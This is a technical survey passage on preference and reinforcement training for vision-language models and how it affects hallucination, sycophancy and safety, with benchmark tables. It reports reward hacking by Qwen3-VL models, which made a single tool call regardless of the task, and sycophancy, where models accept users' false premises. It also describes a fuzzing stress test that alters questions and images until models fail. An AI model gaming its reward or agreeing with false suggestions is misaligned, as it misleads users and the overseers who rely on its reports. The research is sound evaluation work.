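MPO raised the average score on text-only tests even though its dataset, MMPR, contains no text-only examples. The largest gains were on science theorems (15.6% to 20.8%) and on following precise instructions (52.3% to 56.4%). The instruction-following gain is plausible because MMPR treats solutions without a clear final answer as rejected. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.2% to 71.0%. OmniDPO also raised scores on general tests of audio and image understanding, by an average of 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6% for MiniCPM-o-2.6.

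A stable average can hide losses on individual tests. Think-in-Safety barely changed LLaVA-CoT's average on five general tests, which went from 61.5% to 61.1%. That average includes a rise from 42.4% to 59.6% on VizWiz, which uses photographs and questions from blind people. Many VizWiz questions cannot be answered from the photograph, so a model that declines more often may score better. The average on the other four tests fell from 66.3% to 61.5%. Accuracy on VQAv2, which asks ordinary questions about photographs, fell from 73.2% to 61.6%.

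### Do these aims pull against each other?

If annotators give only one overall preference, we can't tell whether they chose an answer because it was safer or because it was more helpful. BeaverTails-V therefore labels safety and helpfulness separately. When Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on the helpfulness labels alone, GPT-4o judged its answers safer than the original model's in 23.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. With DPO on the safety labels alone, the figure was 79.3%.

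Safe RLHF-V trains a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the safety labels, and the policy then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping the cost below a limit. It minimises

− helpfulness + λ · harm

and updates the weight λ during training:

new λ = λ + α · (harm − limit)

The constant α sets the size of each update. If it is 0.1 and the harm score is 2 above the limit, λ rises by 0.2 and safety counts for more. Once the answers are safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Ji and colleagues also cap λ because the model could otherwise collapse. When they fixed λ instead, the results for Qwen2-VL-7B depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. When λ could adjust, helpfulness and safety both ended near a 70% win rate whatever its starting value.

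The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model predicted 82.2% of helpfulness choices correctly, but the cost model predicted only 54.5% of safety choices. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%. A developer with few safety labels might therefore train the policy against a cost model that is little better than guessing.

On BeaverTails-V, the version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with Safe RLHF-V won 77.0% of comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and 57.9% on safety. The safety gain was much smaller than with safety labels alone. Helpfulness and safety do not conflict in every dataset, though. As the number of SPA-VL pairs grew from 100 to 90,000, DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's score on a separate text test of helpfulness from 51 to 70 and reduced its unsafe answers from 43.4% to 0.75%.

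Training against hallucination can also affect helpfulness and safety. In the same evaluation by Ji and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 trained with RLHF-V won 56.2% of comparisons on safety but only 11.0% on helpfulness, while LLaVA-RLHF won 43.5% on safety and 73.8% on helpfulness. A model that writes less has fewer chances to help or to do harm, and RLHF-V's corrections often delete text, whereas LLaVA-RLHF's reward favoured fuller answers.

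## How do current models use this stage, and does it reduce their hallucinations?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added one round of preference training to a finished model and measured the change. Developers of newer open models plan several stages after instruction tuning, and preferences between answers guide only part of that training. Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published detailed accounts of these stages for their 2025 model families, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. A later study tested the InternVL3.5 models after each stage.

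### Qwen3-VL: preference as one part of the reward

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the developers already use reward models during instruction tuning to filter out poor training examples. The reward models score each candidate example for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness, and check whether the answer interprets the image correctly. Sun and colleagues had gained almost nothing from filtering this way, but their reward model was much weaker.

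For the versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering, the developers also filtered the mathematics problems by giving them to a text-only model without their pictures and removing every problem it could still solve. This addresses a weakness found in the mDPO experiments, where a model learned as much from preference pairs without the images as with them.

The smaller models then go through distillation. They first learn to imitate a stronger model's answers. They then write their own answers, and training moves the probability they give each token towards the stronger model's, so they get feedback on every token of on-policy data. The distillation data contains only text, so it cannot directly teach a model to perceive images better, but the developers report large improvements in reasoning about images as well as text.

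Reinforcement learning comes last, in two parts. The first uses about 30,000 problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and locating objects, where a program can check the answer. The second, called general reinforcement learning, covers image descriptions, questions about pictures, document reading and other everyday tasks. Its reward has two main components:

- instruction following, which includes limits on content, length and format;
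- preference alignment, which covers helpfulness, factual accuracy and style in open-ended answers.

This reward does not score hallucination separately, but factual accuracy covers some of it. The developers also use general reinforcement learning to correct false expectations that they believe instruction tuning has ingrained. They chose tasks that provoke such errors and have checkable answers, including counting objects in unusual pictures and reading difficult clock faces. For instance, a model asked to count the legs in a drawing of a five-legged dog may answer "four". Training on such pictures directly penalises answers that follow the language prior instead of the image.

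Some faults, such as switching languages mid-answer, are too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to correct efficiently, because an online method can penalise only the errors the policy makes during training. The developers therefore collected prompts known to provoke these faults and penalised the faults in the model's responses.

Fixed rules supply part of the reward. For the rest, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or the text model Qwen3 compares each answer with a reference answer. The reference makes the judge less dependent on its own image recognition, as the human captions did in LLaVA-RLHF. However, Qwen3 does not process the image, so, like the judge in MMHal-Bench, it may mark a correct detail as wrong if the reference leaves it out.

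Qwen3-VL's developers also encountered reward hacking when training it to use tools while examining an image. One reward scored the final answer and another the reasoning, but in early experiments, models learned to make a single tool call however difficult the task was. They added a third reward that compares the number of calls with an estimate of how many the task needs.

On HallusionBench, the set of questions about misleading images, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 66.7 in the version that reasons before answering and 63.2 in the version that answers directly. The 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher, at 67.4 and 63.8. GPT-5 scored 65.7 with high reasoning effort and 53.7 with minimal effort. Reasoning before answering therefore seems to help more than size on this test. But these scores are for finished models, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

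### InternVL3.5: offline pairs, then online training

InternVL3.5 keeps a separate stage for preference pairs. Its developers apply MPO, the extended form of DPO, to about 200,000 pairs and then train the model online on about 70,000 questions. Most of these questions come from the same source as the pairs, and the developers kept those answered correctly in 20% to 80% of earlier attempts.

The online method is GSPO, a relative of GRPO. GRPO limits how much one update can change each token's probability, while GSPO limits the geometric mean of these changes across the whole answer. If one token in a 100-token answer doubles in probability and the others stay the same, the mean change is a factor of about 1.007.

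*InternVL3.5* reports the resources each step used for the 8-billion-parameter model and the resulting score, averaged over seven tests of mathematics and reasoning with images.

| Training after instruction tuning | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 |
| Online, one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| Online, two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then online | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

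MPO gained 2.7 points in about 300 GPU hours. Online training then added 4.0 points in about 5,500 GPU hours, so MPO gained roughly 12 times as much per hour. However, the answers in MPO's preference pairs already existed, and the 300 hours probably exclude the time spent writing them.

The developers argue that MPO prepares the model for online training by giving it better answers to learn from. The table only weakly supports this. One pass of online training gained 3.7 points without MPO and 4.0 points after it, so the gains from MPO and online training are mostly additive. Still, MPO followed by one pass of online training beat two passes of online training alone, with about half the compute.

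Other sizes improved by similar amounts. From instruction tuning to the end of online training, the average score rose by 12.2 points for the model with 2 billion parameters and 6.5 points for the largest, with 241 billion.

Progress on hallucination was less consistent. At 8 billion parameters, HallusionBench scores rose from 49.9 for InternVL3 to 54.5, but at 14 billion they fell from 55.1 to 54.0. POPE scores fell by between 0.2 and 3.9 points at all five sizes that the two families share. POPE's faulty labels make small differences hard to interpret, and the two families also differ in their language models and training data. The developers suspect that their work on text and reasoning slightly harmed the models' general understanding of images.

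### What changes when preference becomes one reward among several

A preference pair compares whole answers, while a reward with several parts lets developers check format with a rule, numbers with a program and tone with a judge. They can also add a part when a model learns to exploit the existing ones, as the Qwen team did for tool calls.

The change can reinforce hallucinations. Suppose a model is asked how many cars are on the street and writes, "A pedestrian waits at the lights next to two grey cars, so the answer is two." The count is correct, but there is no pedestrian. A program that checks only the final number gives full credit, and training then makes the whole response more probable, including the invented pedestrian. A person comparing this response with one that left out the pedestrian could have marked the one with the pedestrian as worse.

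How much this matters depends on what else the reward checks. Qwen3-VL's general stage rewards factual accuracy, but its developers do not publish how much weight it gets. InternVL3.5's online stage targets reasoning, and its developers describe no reward for avoiding invented details. Some preference pairs in the original MPO dataset did target such details, by having the model finish an answer without seeing the image. The InternVL3.5 developers do not say how many of the pairs in the later version they used were of this kind.

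### The same models after each stage

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four InternVL3.5 models after pretraining, instruction tuning, MPO and online reinforcement learning. Its benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions about images, including 900 yes-or-no questions. The benchmark's broad definition of hallucination includes false facts, invented citations and failure to decline unanswerable questions.

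About 200 of the questions test sycophancy, which here means accepting a false suggestion from the user. One question is whether the cancer in a scan is very serious, when the scan shows no cancer. Another mentions that a desk setup typically includes a mouse, but the mouse is masked in the picture. Gemini-3-Flash answered that there was a mouse, while Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly. Many of these questions contain false premises similar to those Khayatan and colleagues studied.

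The table gives the share of answers with a hallucination, first for all questions and then for those on sycophancy.

| Model | Questions | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After MPO | After online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | All | 40.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| 8B | Sycophancy | 18.5% | 26.5% | 28.0% | 36.5% |
| 14B | All | 40.8% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| 14B | Sycophancy | 24.5% | 30.5% | 31.0% | 39.0% |
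| 30B | All | 40.4% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| 30B | Sycophancy | 12.5% | 22.0% | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| 38B | All | 39.2% | 37.5% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 38B | Sycophancy | 26.5% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 33.5% |

Between instruction tuning and the end of online training, the overall hallucination rate on UniHall rose by about one point in three models and fell by about one point in the 30B model. Over the same stages, the four models' reasoning scores rose by 6 to 8 points. The training improved reasoning, as its developers intended, but did not generally reduce hallucination on this benchmark.

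The small overall change combines larger changes in opposite directions. All four models improved by 1.5 to 4.8 points on roughly 600 questions about attributes such as colour and number, but got worse by 0.5 to 5 points on 200 questions about whether an object was present.

Every InternVL3.5 version failed at least 99.5% of the time on questions that a model should decline to answer. These questions make up more than a third of UniHall's instruction category, and results on them barely differed between versions, so the category's average is a poor measure of any training stage's effect.

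### Does reinforcement learning make models more sycophantic?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning for helpfulness makes models more sycophantic. The sycophancy rate did rise by 9 to 10 points after instruction tuning in the 8B, 14B and 38B models, or 17 to 20 more sycophantic answers out of 200 in each model. Two other measures in the study show the same pattern. Most of the rise came during online training, and MPO added at most six answers.

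The 30B model is an exception, with a rate of 22.0% both after instruction tuning and at the end. It is also the only mixture-of-experts model of the four, with about 3 billion parameters active for each token. One such model is not enough to tell whether the design made the difference.

Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the rise in sycophancy. In the 30B model, the rise came earlier, when instruction tuning increased the rate from 12.5% to 22.0%. The 8B and 14B models also became more sycophantic at that stage, by 8 and 6 points.

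Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B does not fit the claim either. Its reinforcement-learning version had a sycophancy rate of 22.0%, compared with 23.0% for the version with supervised training only. With reasoning turned on, the rates were 26.0% and 24.5%, respectively.

The helpfulness explanation is also doubtful for InternVL3.5, because its developers describe no reward for being helpful. They trained it online on questions that it could answer correctly some of the time. Since these questions all have an answer, a model loses no reward by always accepting the question as posed. This could teach it to go along with false suggestions even if nobody rewarded agreement. Alternatively, training may have made the models more likely to say "yes", which would also explain why they more often reported objects that were absent. The share of "yes" answers at each stage would help test this, but Zhou and colleagues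 do not report it.

They also blame reinforcement learning for Gemini's long answers with unsupported details. However, they tested only finished Gemini models, so they could not determine which stage of training caused the problem. The same limit applies to their sycophancy rates for GPT-5 (29.0%), GPT-5.1 (17.0%) and GPT-5.2 (21.5%), which have no earlier checkpoints for comparison.

Another claim is that stronger reasoning can make a model less faithful to the image. One piece of evidence is that Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated slightly more often than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (32.7% against 29.8%), but these models differ in much more than reasoning. MiMo-VL allows a closer comparison because the same model can answer with or without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on lowered the hallucination rate on questions about objects from 32.0% to 29.6% in the reinforcement-learning version and from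 33.5% to 29.4% in the supervised version.

### How far the judges agree with people

The UniHall results given so far use the study's general rate, for which each answer is judged as a whole. Zhou and colleagues had people assess some of the answers and compared four automatic measures with the human judgments. Kappa again measures agreement beyond chance.

| Measure | How it works | Agreement with people | Kappa |
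|---|---|---|---|
| General rate | compares the answer with known correct and false answers | 74.1% | 0.48 |
| Breakdown rate | splits the answer into claims and checks each automatically, without GPT | 64.4% | 0.34 |
| Structured rate | has GPT split the answer and check the claims | 62.4% | 0.29 |
| Graded score | has GPT rate the severity of the hallucination from 0 to 10 | 80.2% | 0.55 |

The study's figures imply that people found a hallucination in about 31% of these answers. A judge that never reported one would have agreed with them about 69% of the time, more often than either claim-by-claim measure did. Checking claims separately worked well for making preference pairs in RLAIF-V, but it was not a good test here.

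The general rate flagged about 90% of the hallucinations that people found, but people had accepted roughly 45% of the answers it flagged. It also depends on false answers that annotators wrote in advance, so it misses invented details that resemble none of them. At least 16% of the questions have no listed false answer. The rate is therefore better suited to comparing versions of one model than to estimating how often that model hallucinates.

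The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5 hallucinated less often than Gemini-3-Flash by the general rate (26.0% against 32.0%) but more often by the structured rate (44.8% against 42.6%). Qwen3-VL-8B was more than twice as sycophantic as Qwen2.5-VL-7B by the general rate (25.5% against 11.5%), but the structured rate was 37.5% for both. Khayatan and colleagues had found the newer Qwen model better at rejecting false premises, so UniHall alone does not establish that it became more sycophantic. The benefit of reasoning in MiMo-VL is similarly uncertain, because the breakdown rate for its reinforcement-learning version rose from 50.7% to 58.2% when reasoning was on.

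Zhou and colleagues report the graded score, which agrees best with human judgement, for only two stages of the 38B InternVL3.5 model. From pretraining to the end of online training, the overall score improved slightly, from 27.1 to 26.4 on a scale where 100 is worst, but the sycophancy score worsened from 17.7 to 21.6. They report no graded score after instruction tuning, so we can't separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning.

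### Changing the questions until a model fails

Models can do well on a fixed test and still fail when someone rewords the question or alters the picture. Zhou and colleagues therefore built an automatic stress test based on fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to find ones that break it.

The program may alter the text by adding irrelevant sentences, piling up redundant conditions, mentioning a misleading object and then saying it doesn't matter, or citing an expert who is wrong. It may also alter the image by adding stickers and logos, lowering its quality or changing its style, or supply several pictures with an instruction to use only one. The alterations made the average prompt about 17 times as long.

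The program searches for the combination that causes the most hallucinations in each type of question, using a fifth of the benchmark. The stronger of two search methods first tries 1,024 combinations on four questions each. It then runs 16 more trials, favouring combinations that look promising while still exploring others, and tests the best three on all the questions set aside for the search. In one case, Gemini-3-Flash correctly answered that a picture contained no car, but changed its answer after the program restyled the picture and added a misleading remark.

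The next table compares the ordinary test with this search. The figures are general hallucination rates, and "refusal" means questions the model should decline to answer.

| Model | All, ordinary | All, altered | Refusal, ordinary | Refusal, altered | Sycophancy, ordinary | Sycophancy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 42.7% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 49.9% | 98.0% | 57.0% | 25.5% | 36.0% |
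| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 38.7% | 85.5% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.0% | 51.3% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 34.0% | 53.0% |

All four models hallucinated more overall, and three became more sycophantic. Zhou and colleagues write that refusal is among the abilities that suffer most, but three of the models did much better on the refusal questions after the search. One of the alterations tells the model to answer only from what is visible, which may have made it more likely to decline.

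The rise in other errors may be partly due to the altered images themselves. Blurring or restyling an image can hide the detail needed to answer the question, and then a wrong answer reflects missing evidence as well as a model that is easily misled. The results also probably contain a copying mistake, because Qwen3-VL-8B's figures for the altered images are identical in every category to Gemini-3-Flash's in a milder version of the test.

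The stress tests did not include any InternVL3.5 model, so they leave open whether MPO or online training makes a model harder to mislead.
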